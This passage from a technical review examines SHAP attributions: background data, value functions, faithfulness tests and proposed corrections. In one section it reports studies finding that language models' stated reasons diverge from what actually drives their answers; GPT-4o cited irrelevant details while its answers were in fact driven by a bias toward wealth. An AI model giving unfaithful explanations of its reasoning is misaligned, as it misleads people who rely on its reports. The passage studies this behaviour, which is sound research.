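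The researchers probably didn't set removed features to their averages, because SHAP with averages came seventh out of eight. Using averages for removal should have given it an advantage, at least for the logistic regressions, where matching the removal values gives the best possible ranking for lowering the prediction. The result is consistent with setting removed features to zero, but this isn't proof. This deletion test tracks the model's uncertainty, which is highest at a prediction of 50% and falls again if removing features takes the prediction further, so even a version of SHAP that matches the removal values may not score best. The researchers may also have used some other removal value, or a different one for each version.

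SHAP with zeros led only narrowly, scoring 0.11 against 0.16 for ordinary marginal SHAP, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.10. Until the removal value is known, this result is poor evidence that SHAP with zeros describes these models more faithfully.

The background of zeros could also explain why that version was confusing. The researchers fed raw numerical features to the models, so this background compares a pregnant woman with someone whose age and blood pressure are zero. An ordinary age can then get a large SHAP value, which doesn't help a reviewer see what is unusual about the case.

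### Why the two studies do not conflict

Selbæk and Hammer found that faithfulness correlation almost always identifies a damaged explanation, while Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that deletion and insertion scores don't predict which explanations help people. Both findings can be true because the studies used different scores and compared different explanations. The damaged explanations were wrong about the model, whereas the eight versions of SHAP were mostly reasonable answers to different questions, and even a good faithfulness score needn't predict which question a reviewer wants answered.

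The studies also judged the explanations against different standards. An explanation that reproduces the model's predictions perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. Because reviewers already have the risk score and the data, such an explanation can improve their decisions only if it helps them recognize when the model is wrong. Deletion and insertion tests also use the ranking of every feature, up to 54 in the fraud data, whereas participants saw only four features, so two explanations with very different scores could have looked identical to them.

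Rebuilding predictions is a good test of whether smoothed SHAP curves contain information about the model as a whole. It can't show that one applicant's SHAP values are right, because averaging over applicants removes much of what is specific to each. In the product example, the SHAP values at (2, 1.5) plus the average prediction equal exactly 3, while the curves give 2.5. The analyst study tested explanations of single cases, but it can't show whether they were faithful, since people may prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to the model.

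Neither study tested whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation. Testing this would require showing reviewers intact and deliberately damaged explanations of the same cases, then measuring whether the damage changes their decisions.

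## Evaluations that use SHAP as the reference answer

Some researchers score an explanation by how closely it agrees with SHAP instead of using removal tests. They use this method to evaluate fast approximations of SHAP, which they compare with KernelSHAP, and the reasons that language models give for their answers. The comparison itself doesn't require values to replace removed features, but its result depends on the value function and background data used to compute the SHAP values.

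Those choices can reverse the score. In the earlier model that adds up four numbers, the exact SHAP values for (1, 2, 3, 4) were 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a background of zeros, and −4, −3, −2 and −1 with a uniform background. If someone explains this prediction by saying that every feature raised it, x₄ the most and x₁ the least, the explanation matches the first set of values but has the wrong sign for every feature when compared with the second.

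| Agreement measure | SHAP with zeros | SHAP with uniform background |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of sizes | 1 | −1 |
| Shared features in the top two | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Matching signs for this input | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Matching directions across many inputs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Low agreement on the first three measures does not necessarily mean that either explanation is wrong. The last measure depends only on whether a feature's SHAP value rises or falls as the feature's value increases. In a model without interactions, changing the background shifts all of a feature's SHAP values by the same amount, so the direction stays the same.

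When features interact, changing the background data can even reverse the sign of the correlation between a feature and its SHAP value. For f = x₁·x₂ and a single background row (b₁, b₂), the SHAP value of x₁ is ½ × (x₁ − b₁) × (x₂ + b₂). If the features are independent and standard normal, the correlation between x₁ and its SHAP value is 0.71 with the background row (0, 1) and −0.71 with (0, −1).

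### Checking an approximation

KernelSHAP is a valid reference for a faster method if both use the same value function and background data. Any difference between their results is then estimation error from one or both methods, so KernelSHAP has to run long enough to make its own error small. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their neural networks with long KernelSHAP runs in this way.

If the approximation and the reference use different backgrounds, comparing them is a poor way to measure approximation error. In the four-number model, a perfect method with a background of zeros would differ from the exact values for the uniform background by 5 on every feature. A method with the same background of zeros and an approximation error of 0.1 would look about equally bad.

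AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used a faster method than KernelSHAP because each evaluation required running a language model. Their method adds features in random orders and averages the changes in the prediction. They estimated 440 model calls per explanation with four random orders, versus 2,205 for KernelSHAP. This estimate counts 22 evaluations per order, but they count about 42 when setting the budget. Using 42 would reduce the saving from fivefold to about 2.6-fold. The estimate doesn't address accuracy, which one could check by explaining a few cases with both methods and the same background rows.

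An even better check is to compare SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a linear model, where their values match exactly if Integrated Gradients starts from the average of SHAP's background data. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, confirmed that the values from their implementations differed by less than one millionth. They rightly present this as a check of the code, not as evidence that the two methods agree in general.

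### Language models' stated reasons

Scoring a language model's stated reasons against SHAP is harder to justify, because the two may describe different things. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues gave four open language models rows of financial data as text and asked them for the probability of bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of a professional licence. They computed SHAP values for 250 rows per dataset, using five K-means cluster centres as the background.

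In separate prompts, they named one feature at a time and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. The reference answer came from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values. They counted correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative, and the rest as neutral.

Average agreement ranged from 25.0% to 57.2%, depending on the model and whether the prompt also asked for a short explanation. Random guessing would give 33%. The best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched SHAP on 27 of 47 features. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models cannot identify a feature's impact on their classifications without examples to learn from. They acknowledge that the SHAP values may depend on the background data and the number of evaluations.

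The wording of the prompt is probably a bigger problem than the background. The question is about how a feature affects the task, not the model's own predictions, and the prompt includes neither a case nor a prediction. On the licence data, two of the four models had AUCs of about 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Such a model's answer could be correct about how a feature relates to licence expiry and still disagree with the SHAP values for its own poor predictions.

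A companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), calls SHAP an "audit baseline" and treats explanations that disagree with it as ones that may be unfaithful. The study used LendingClub data, three language models and again five cluster centres. In all three models' own explanations, a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values suggested the opposite at high ratios. This disagreement justifies investigating Gemma's predictions, but it doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

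The same study's comparison of the language models with LightGBM shows how correlated features can complicate an audit. According to the SHAP values, higher interest rates raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered it in all three language models. Lenders usually charge risky borrowers more, so the language models' pattern is more intuitive. LightGBM may have learned the reverse because it also used the loan's sub-grade, which is closely tied to the interest rate, so both sets of SHAP values could be accurate for their own models.

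### Reasons from one model, SHAP values from another

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared how sentences ranked by influence, but not whether each sentence raised or lowered the rating. Their models rated the quality of teachers' feedback in transcripts of mathematics lessons on a scale from 1 to 7. They fine-tuned eight smaller BERT-type models and computed SHAP values for them, treating each sentence as a feature. They also asked nine larger language models to rate the transcripts and list the ten most influential sentences.

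The language models' lists had little in common with the top ten by SHAP value. The average Jaccard similarity (shared sentences divided by all the sentences on either list) was 0.085, which means one or two shared sentences out of ten. Two random lists of ten from a 100-sentence transcript would share one on average. The average rank correlation was 0.062.

Bueno and colleagues computed SHAP values only for the fine-tuned models and collected lists only from the language models, so these figures can't show that the language models misreported their reasons. The researchers suggest that the low agreement comes mainly from the explanation method, but a difference between the models could produce the same result.

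Bueno and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which provide more direct evidence. Removing ten sentences in order of SHAP value changed the fine-tuned models' ratings by an average of 0.018 points per sentence. Removing the sentences that each language model had listed changed its own ratings by 0.017. By this measure the two methods did about equally well, although they conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful. However, the fine-tuned models' ratings vary less, so a change of the same size is larger relative to that variation. The most accurate fine-tuned model's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.77 for the most accurate language model.

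Removing the sentences the language models chose from the fine-tuned models' input changed the ratings much less than removing the sentences ranked highest by SHAP value. This is unsurprising, since the SHAP values came from those same fine-tuned models.

CC-SHAP avoids the mismatch by using one model throughout. It computes how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation, and treats similar contributions as a sign of faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested it and six other metrics on pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but only the first should give "researcher" as the reason. For that model, a good metric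 should score the "researcher" explanation higher than the "lawyer" one. All seven metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. CC-SHAP could fail because both explanations may rely on the same words in the question.

### SHAP compared with interventions inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP instead of assuming it was correct. They studied the features of a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or tone. Researchers can strengthen a feature or switch it off, then measure how the language model's output changes.

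The experiment used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. They explained the probes with SHAP, using 100 training sentences as the background, and averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 other sentences.

They then strengthened 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how far each change shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and these shifts, with signs ignored for importance and included for direction.

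| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

(* = statistically significant after correction for the number of tests on that probe.)

SHAP's importance ranking was weakly related to the measured effects, and its direction showed no significant relationship to them. In ten random draws of 20 features each, no result was significant after correction for multiple tests. But a weak correlation is hard to detect in samples this small, and SHAP's average importance correlations in those draws, 0.26 and 0.19, were similar to those in the table.

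The direction result says less about SHAP than it seems to, because averaging signed SHAP values almost erases their direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is

weight × (its average in the explained sentences − its average in the background)

Both groups of sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference in brackets is zero apart from sampling noise, and its sign is random. The same happens with the neural network. The size of the average is still somewhat informative, because the noise is larger for features with large weights and variable activity. The probe weights kept their signs, which may be why they did much better on direction.

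SHAP values for individual sentences provide a fairer test, but they did only slightly better. When the researchers switched off features that were active in a sentence, the effects on the linear probe correlated with the SHAP values at 0.14 for direction and 0.20 for importance. For the neural network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.08.

The correlation could also be low even if the SHAP values were perfectly accurate, because they explain a probe, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. The probe might use a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to find out whether the features affect the language model's output. Their result is a good reason not to use a probe's SHAP values as the reference answer for which features affect GPT-2's output.

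Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence of accuracy. On the neural-network probe, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.62 with SHAP. An evaluation that used SHAP as the reference answer would have rated Integrated Gradients fairly good, but its correlation with the measured effects was less than half as high.

In a further test, the researchers knew which edit had changed the sentiment. SHAP identified the features that changed when they added a short clause containing a sentiment word (AUC 0.79), but did little better than chance when they deleted a sentiment word (0.52). They suggest that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position may also matter, because the added clause always came at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere.

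### Measuring the effects directly

To find out whether a language model's stated reasons match what influences its answers, an evaluator can change the question and see whether the answers change. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, do this for concepts such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms. GPT-4o identifies the concepts in a question and rewrites it with one of them changed or removed. The effect of concept C on the answers to question x is then

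effect(x, C) = average over the rewritten questions of KL( answers to the rewritten question ‖ answers to x )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. The researchers also record how often the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation across concepts between the effects and these rates.

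One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 and their tasks had an effect of 0.03, but the explanations always cited the tasks and never mentioned wealth. This question's score was −0.34. Comparing the effects with the explanations shows what was left out, without requiring SHAP values.

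On a set of 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On a set of 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The 90% intervals are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the bias questions), so the order of the models is uncertain. Newer models may behave differently.

Direct measurement still requires someone to choose the alternatives, much as SHAP requires background data. In the bake-sale example, swapping the men's wealth changed GPT-3.5's answers differently from removing it, so the size of the effect depends on which edits the average includes. Matton and colleagues also found mistakes in the rewritten questions. One edit meant to swap two people's races also swapped their genders, and another removed a patient's gender but left the word "he".

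The method changes one concept at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes fails when two concepts are correlated. Both may then seem unimportant, as with permutation importance. A single score can also hide a serious omission. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

SHAP can still suggest which claims to test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses SHAP and other tools to draft explanations of how a trained program plays a computer game. The model then checks uncertain claims by editing the state of the game and running the program again. Predictions based on the final explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 17% for the same system without the checks. Some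 of this gain may come from using the same editing tool for both the checks and the scoring. Kim and colleagues also note that the test questions come from each explanation's own claims, so the questions may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims.

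## Corrections to the attributions and how well they work

Most corrections to SHAP keep the Shapley formula and change what goes into it, such as the value function, the features that count as players or the background data. A correction can introduce a new bias, as when methods that avoid off-manifold inputs tend to give more credit to proxy features.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

KernelSHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) changed only this step, by estimating the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. They compared several ways of estimating it.

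Their Gaussian method treats the features as jointly normal, so it needs only their averages and covariances. The expected values of the missing features are then

μ_M + Σ_MK Σ_KK⁻¹ (x_K − μ_K)

where K stands for the known features, M for the missing ones, μ for averages and Σ for covariances. For two standard normal features, this is the earlier rule of multiplying the known value by the correlation.

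The copula method allows each feature to have any distribution. It converts each value to its rank, then to the matching point of a standard normal distribution, so an income at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. It then applies the Gaussian formula and converts the results back. According to *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021), this method is very flexible about single features but quite restrictive about the dependence between them. For example, if x₂ = x₁² and x₁ is symmetric around zero, their correlation is zero, so the Gaussian and copula methods both treat them as independent even though x₁ determines x₂.

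The nearest-neighbour method assumes no particular shape. It gives each training row the weight

exp( −D² / 2σ² )

where D is the row's distance from the input on the known features, and averages the model's outputs with these weights. If the bandwidth σ is small, only the closest rows matter and the estimate is noisy. If σ is large, all rows count almost equally and the result approaches marginal SHAP. In the example f = x₁ with input (2, 1.5) and plenty of data, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives the unused x₂ a credit of 0.59, close to the exact conditional value of 0.6. A bandwidth of 1 gives it 0.3, and a very large one gives it nothing.

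When many features are known, few training rows are close to the input on all of them. Aas and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour method worked very well for small coalitions but did worse than the Gaussian and copula methods for larger ones. They therefore also tried using nearest neighbours for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

An analyst can train a regression model to estimate the conditional expectation without estimating a distribution, because the conditional expectation is the prediction of f(x) from the known features that has the smallest squared error. The analyst can train a separate model for every coalition, or a single model that takes the list of missing features as an extra input. Ten features form 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so separate models have to be quick to train.

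In simulations with three features, Aas and colleagues measured each method's average absolute error against exact conditional SHAP values over 1,000 predictions. With a linear model and normal features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They say KernelSHAP may give "a completely wrong answer" for highly dependent features, which is true only if conditional SHAP values are the right answer. For a linear model, KernelSHAP's values are almost exact marginal SHAP values, so most of the measured error is the difference between the marginal and conditional value functions.

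*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) found that methods that assume a particular data distribution were the most accurate when the assumption was correct or nearly so. For real data, where the distribution is usually unknown, it recommends either a generative method, which learns to produce realistic replacements for missing values, or a regression of the same form as the model being explained.

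### Tabular foundation models

A recent approach uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given a training table and new rows, it predicts the outcomes for those rows without retraining. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, applied it to every coalition in turn.

In a simulation with eight normally distributed features, TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, but methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data were more accurate. The methods that assumed normality became notably less accurate when the data came from a different distribution.

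On real data, the researchers measured how far each estimated value function v̂ was from the model's prediction:

MSE_v = average over coalitions and test rows of ( f(x) − v̂(S) )²

Lower scores are better, and exact conditional expectations would give the lowest score on average. That score is above zero because the known features usually don't determine the prediction. The table gives the best TabPFN result and the best result from the other conditional methods on five public datasets.

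| Dataset (features) | Model explained | Marginal | Best other method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features (7) | Projection pursuit regression | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features (8) | Projection pursuit regression | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | Partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
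| Adult income (14) | CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The wine result does not fit Olsen and Christensen's conclusion that TabPFN is usually best and otherwise only marginally worse. On that dataset, TabPFN achieved only about a fifth of the best method's improvement over marginal SHAP. The gap of 0.058 between the two methods comes from estimation error, because the unavoidable part of the score is the same for every method. TabPFN also did worse than tree-based regressions on both datasets with tree models.

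How much time TabPFN saves also depends on the method it is compared with. On the full abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes on a graphics card, while a generative neural network took almost 12 hours on an ordinary processor. But separate projection pursuit regressions, which have the same form as the model, took under 4 minutes and scored 1.185, close to the generative network's 1.180. On the diabetes data, separate linear regressions took 2 seconds and scored 0.126, while the best TabPFN version took 12 minutes and scored 0.125.

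Larger tables still take a long time to explain. Olsen and Christensen report that explaining the predictions for 162 people in the income data, which has 14 features, took about three days with TabPFN and 35 days with the tree-based alternative. A lighter version of TabPFN reached about the same score in 11 hours.

An explanation can have a low MSE_v and still give credit to features the model doesn't use. For f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂, the exact conditional value function has an MSE_v of 0.18 and the exact marginal one 0.5. Conditional SHAP has the lower error because it uses x₂ to predict x₁, which is also why it gives x₂ credit. Improving the conditional estimate therefore brings the credit for the proxy, x₂, closer to 0.6 rather than zero.

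### Corr-SHAP

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) combines the Gaussian method with a new way of sampling coalitions. It samples fewer coalitions of strongly correlated features, then reweights the results to recover the usual Shapley average. The sampling can affect how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. Any difference from KernelSHAP that remains after convergence must come from how Corr-SHAP fills in missing features.

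By default, it replaces missing features with their expected values instead of averaging the model's output over their possible values. The two methods are equivalent for a linear model but not for a tree. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is above 1 and 0 otherwise, and the input is again (2, 1.5) with a correlation of 0.8. If only x₂ is known, the expected x₁ is 1.2, so filling in that value gives an output of 1. The correct conditional expectation of the output is 0.63, because x₁ could still be below 1. Filling in expected values therefore raises the credit given to x₂, which the model doesn't use, from 0.24 to 0.5.

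El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP with XGBoost, a tree model, on two medical datasets (768 and 303 patients) and two synthetic ones. They claim that Corr-SHAP gives lower variance and more stable rankings than KernelSHAP. But their plots show how SHAP values vary across cases and features, not across repeated runs, and the paper reports neither errors against exact values nor running times. The median ratio of Corr-SHAP to KernelSHAP values was 1.0000 on all four datasets, which suggests the values are similar in size but doesn't show that either method is accurate.

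In one synthetic dataset, the label depends only on the sign of x₁, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are near-copies of x₁ with correlations of about 0.99. Corr-SHAP spread the credit fairly evenly over all four features, while the other methods gave most of it to x₁ or x₂. El Hamdi and colleagues call this concentration "feature collapse" and say that only Corr-SHAP's attributions agree with how they generated the data. An even split is roughly what conditional SHAP should produce for near-copies. However, x₁ alone determines the label, so a method that gives x₁ nearly all the credit could describe both the data and the model correctly.

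### Treating correlated features as one player

If two features carry almost the same information, an analyst may not need to know how SHAP divides credit between them. *groupShapley* (2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features, so the features in a group become known together.

The earlier product model shows what this preserves. For f = x₁·x₂ with input (4, 3) and independent features that average 2 and 1, the SHAP values were 4 and 6. If we add an exact copy of x₂, a retrained model might use x₂, the copy, or their average, with identical predictions on real data. The table gives the marginal SHAP values for each version, with (2, 1, 1) as the background row.

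| Model and value function | x₁, x₂ and copy separately | x₁ and the group |
|---|---|---|
| Uses x₂, marginal | 4, 6, 0 | 4, 6 |
| Uses the copy, marginal | 4, 0, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Uses their average, marginal | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Any of the three, conditional | 4⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔ | 4, 6 |

The group's credit is 6 in every row, so neither retraining nor the choice of value function changes it here. But the explanation no longer shows which copy the model uses. That may not matter when the features are two measurements of the same tumour, but it would matter to an auditor who needs to know whether a model uses an applicant's postcode or income.

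Grouping also reduces off-manifold inputs in marginal SHAP. All the features in a group come from either the input or the same background row, so grouping age with life stage prevents combinations such as age 35 with the life stage "older". Unrealistic combinations between groups can still occur, and so can proxy credit between groups under conditional SHAP.

A simpler method computes the usual SHAP values and then adds them up for each group. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), which uses hospital data, calls this "feature packing" and recommends it for related measurements such as height, weight and body mass index. Neither this method nor treating the group as one player requires retraining, but the two can give different results. In the conditional row of the table, adding up gives the copies 5⅓ instead of 6. The results can also differ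 when the features are independent. In the earlier model f = x₁·x₂·x₃, each feature gets about a third of the credit, so x₂ and x₃ get about two thirds in total, but they would get half as a single player.

For importance over many cases, feature packing uses the variance of the summed SHAP values:

Var(φᵢ + φⱼ) = Var(φᵢ) + Var(φⱼ) + 2 Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ)

The covariance matters when one feature cancels noise in another. In the suppressor example, f = x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, the marginal SHAP values have variances of 2 and 1, but their sum has a variance of 1 because the noise cancels. The group's importance therefore reflects the signal s.

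Analysts can group features by meaning, as in the brain-scan study, or by a correlation threshold. Aas and colleagues also propose clustering the SHAP values of dependent features to make explanations easier to read. Columns that encode a single category, such as the job roles in the employee data, are easy to group. In other cases, the choice of groups can determine the ranking, since a large group can outrank any single feature. Choosing the groups before computing SHAP values prevents analysts from picking the grouping that gives the result they want.

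Grouping also takes much less computation. The brain study's 16 groups form 65,536 coalitions, few enough to evaluate all of them with a fast model, while the 179 separate measurements form more than 10⁵³.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Correlation doesn't show whether one feature affects another. Lee and colleagues describe causal methods as intervening through a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. When x₂ becomes known, causal Shapley values treat it as if someone had set it to that value. This affects any features that x₂ causes, but not the causes of x₂.

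Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but use causal knowledge to restrict the average to orderings in which causes become known before their effects. As a result, they no longer satisfy the symmetry axiom, and a cause gets the credit for whatever it reveals about its effects.

For f = x₁, the input (2, 1.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the values of x₁ and x₂ depend on the causal relationship.

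| What produces the correlation | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1.4, 0.6 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A hidden cause of both | 1.4, 0.6 | 2, 0 | 1.4, 0.6 |

(The last asymmetric result equals the conditional one because neither feature causes the other, so both orderings count.)

All three relationships can produce exactly the same data, so an analyst can't determine which row applies from data of this kind, however much there is. Causal Shapley values require a causal graph, whereas asymmetric ones require only a partial order of causes and effects. If the graph or order is wrong, the credit may also be wrong, even if the computation is exact.

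The credit that x₂ gets in the first row can be useful. Suppose a bank's model uses income but not education, and education raises income. A causal explanation gives education credit for its effect through income, which helps someone who wants to know where differences in predictions come from. The same credit would mislead someone checking which fields the model uses.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

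ManifoldShap, the method in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), draws missing values as marginal SHAP does but ignores completed inputs outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) | (xₛ, X₋ₛ) lies in Z ]

The model's behaviour outside Z then can't affect the SHAP values. The paper proves that, among value functions that are robust in this way and average the model's output over a distribution, this one uses a distribution as close as possible to the marginal distribution. It measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

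The earlier model, which outputs x₁ and adds 100 when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 3, shows how the choice of region matters. Here are its SHAP values for the input (2, 1.5).

| Combinations allowed | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All (marginal SHAP) | 6.6 | −4.6 |
| x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 3 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.48 |

Excluding differences above 3 removes almost all of the effect of the extra 100. A limit of 1.24 keeps 95% of real cases, but it forces x₁ to be so close to x₂ that knowing x₂ reveals a lot about x₁, and x₂ gets most of the proxy credit it would have under conditional SHAP. Analysts usually have to estimate the region from data and decide where to set the limit, because too large a region includes unrealistic inputs and too small a region gives credit to proxies.

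RelShap, from Lee and colleagues, uses strict rules instead of an estimated region. It collects these rules from the database's structure, the query that produced the table, and the table itself, and the user checks them. For example, if age determines life stage, RelShap fills in "middle" whenever the age is 35. Age alone then contains the same information as age and life stage together, so RelShap can run the model once for both coalitions.

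A test of RelShap used an artificial loan model with two features, age and life stage. The model's output depended only on whether the applicant was over 50, unless age and life stage contradicted each other, which never happened in the data. Of the coalitions that each method evaluated, 31.8% contained such a contradiction with KernelSHAP, 5.1% with ManifoldShap and 4.8% with conditional SHAP. None did with RelShap, which always gave age the larger SHAP value. The test favours RelShap, because the model's only fault appears when an input breaks the kind of rule that RelShap enforces.

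On nine other datasets, including benchmarks and one synthetic dataset, the usual estimators broke at least one dependency between columns in roughly 64% to 74% of coalitions. RelShap often changed the top three features. Lee and colleagues call these changes meaningful corrections, but the real data had no reference answer, so they could measure only how much the explanations changed.

RelShap doesn't prevent combinations that are unlikely but break no rule. It can also give credit to proxies. If a model uses life stage but not age, either feature is enough to determine the output, so by RelShap's definition each gets half the credit. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules found in small datasets would carry over to the explanations. For example, if every applicant in a table has a different income, income appears to determine every other column. Collecting the rules took at most 12 seconds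 on all but two datasets and about eight minutes on the slowest.

### Choosing and sampling the background

A background that matches the reader's question can also help explain borderline decisions. Vellaichamy and colleagues explain negative predictions near the decision threshold by using correctly predicted positive cases as the background, so the SHAP values show which features separate the two groups. But if the groups differ a lot, marginal SHAP may create many unrealistic inputs by mixing their values.

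Once the population is fixed, a well-chosen small sample can be better than a random one. For the model that adds four numbers, a single row of fives gives exactly the same SHAP values as the full uniform distribution from 0 to 10, whereas 100 random rows gave errors of up to 0.34. The single row works because the model is linear. For f = x² with x standard normal, the average output is 1, but a single row at the average of x gives 0. Two K-means cluster centres, at about −0.8 and 0.8, give 0.64, because replacing rows with cluster centres removes the variation within each cluster.

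*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) uses kernel thinning, which selects a small set of rows whose distribution stays close to that of the full data. Because kernel thinning keeps actual rows, it avoids the shrinkage that cluster centres cause. Compression can't correct a poor choice of population, because it only reproduces that population with fewer rows.

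Repeated runs show how much noise remains. If KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, the average of five marginal SHAP explanations with 100 background rows each is exactly the explanation for all 500 rows together. Five runs therefore give the same estimate as one large run with about the same amount of computation, and they also provide an interval. For example, if five runs give a feature values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09, the average is 0.05 and the 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.08, assuming the runs vary roughly normally. To check whether one feature really ranks above another, an analyst can calculate the difference between their SHAP values in each run and use those differences to compute an interval.

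These intervals cover only variation from the random steps repeated in each run. If every run uses the same model, they don't show how much retraining would change the explanation. They also don't reflect errors that affect every run equally, such as using the wrong population or the model responding strongly to off-manifold inputs.

### Matching the method to the question

Even an accurate SHAP value can lead readers to the wrong conclusion. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients aged 53 have values near zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But in one of the paper's examples, raising the patient's age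 lowers the prediction, even though SHAP values rise with age among similar patients. This can happen because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features.

One proposed card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, along with the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the model is rerun with different ages for those patients. If that range is wide, the SHAP values aren't a reliable guide to how a change in age would affect the prediction. Rerunning the model tests that effect directly, although changing age alone can create unrealistic inputs.

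The table suggests a method for several common questions and gives the main risk that remains.

| Question | Value function | Background | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse this applicant and not others? | Marginal | Accepted applicants | Credit from unrealistic inputs |
| Which fields affect this prediction? | Marginal | People the model is meant for | A field the model uses can have a value of zero |
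| Could information about a protected attribute have affected the decision? | Conditional, with the attribute included | People the model is meant for | Correlation mistaken for use by the model |
| Which genes should a biologist study next? | Conditional | Patients like those under study | Credit to genes that are only correlated with a cause |
| How much do several near-copies matter together? | Marginal, with the copies as one player | People the model is meant for | No information about which copy the model uses |
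| How does the model treat inputs that obey known rules? | Marginal, limited to valid combinations | Rows that obey the rules | Missing or false rules, and proxy credit |
| How much credit should a real-world cause get, including its effects through other features? | Causal | The population that the causal graph describes | An incorrect causal graph |
| What should the applicant change to get a loan? | None (rerun the model with the change) | None | Other features may change too |

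## Corrections to the evaluation and how well they work

Choosing a SHAP value function that suits the question helps little if the test of the explanation assumes a different one. Most proposed corrections to faithfulness tests change how a removed feature is handled. Some aim to replace it with a better value, and others retrain the model without it. Both approaches have problems with correlated features, most clearly when one feature is an exact copy of another.

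### A model that ignores an exact copy

Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Marginal SHAP correctly gives x₁ all the credit. If an evaluator removes x₁ and fills it in from x₂, the filled-in value equals the original, so the prediction doesn't change. Retraining without x₁ doesn't change the prediction either, because the new model learns to use x₂. Either test suggests that x₁ doesn't matter and that the explanation is wrong.

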